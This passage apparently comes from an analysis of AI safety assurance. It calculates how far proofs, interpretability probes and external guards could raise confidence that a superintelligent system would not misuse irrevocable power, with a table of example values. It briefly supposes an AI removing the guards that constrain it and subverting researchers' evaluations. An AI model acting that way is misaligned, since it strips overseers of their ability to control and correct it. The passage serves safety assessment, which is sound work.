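A rough calculation shows what these methods could add to the prior confidence on which a claim without an end date depends. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that a system would never misuse its power. Let c be the probability that a method's assumptions hold for this system. If a proof's assumptions hold, the system is safe, and if they don't, the assessor is no wiser than before. Confidence after the proof is therefore

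c + (1 − c) × 0.5

A probe provides weaker evidence. Suppose that, if its assumptions hold, it would catch 95% of the systems that would misuse their power, and that otherwise it would catch none. Leaving aside false alarms, an assessor who gets no warning from the probe should then have a confidence of

0.5/[0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95c)]

| Probability that the assumptions hold (c) | Confidence after a proof | Confidence after a probe gives no warning |
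|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 52% |
| 50% | 75% | 66% |
| 90% | 95% | 87% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 94% |

An assessor could defend a value of c well above 99% for a division circuit, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend even 10% today for a proof about everything a superintelligence might do with irrevocable power. Probes have worked on planted behaviour, so someone might defend a value between 10% and 50% for them, which would raise confidence from 50% to between 52% and 66%. Scaling laws would add almost nothing, since they don't concern dispositions. A model like those behind the solar probe's sensor could add as much as a good proof, but nobody has one for an AI system.

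Guards can do much more as long as people keep them in place. If a guard would stop 99% of the AIs that tried to misuse their power, an assessor who was 50% confident in the AI could be 99.5% confident in the two together. Almost all of that gain would disappear once the AI could remove the guard.

Combining methods helps most if their assumptions can fail separately. Suppose an assessor uses two probes, each with c at 50%, and neither gives a warning. If their assumptions are independent, confidence rises to 78%. If both depend on the same assumption, it rises only to 67%, barely more than with one probe, and more probes that share the assumption would hardly raise it further. Apollo's claims partly share this problem, because most of them depend on researchers being able to recognise subversion.
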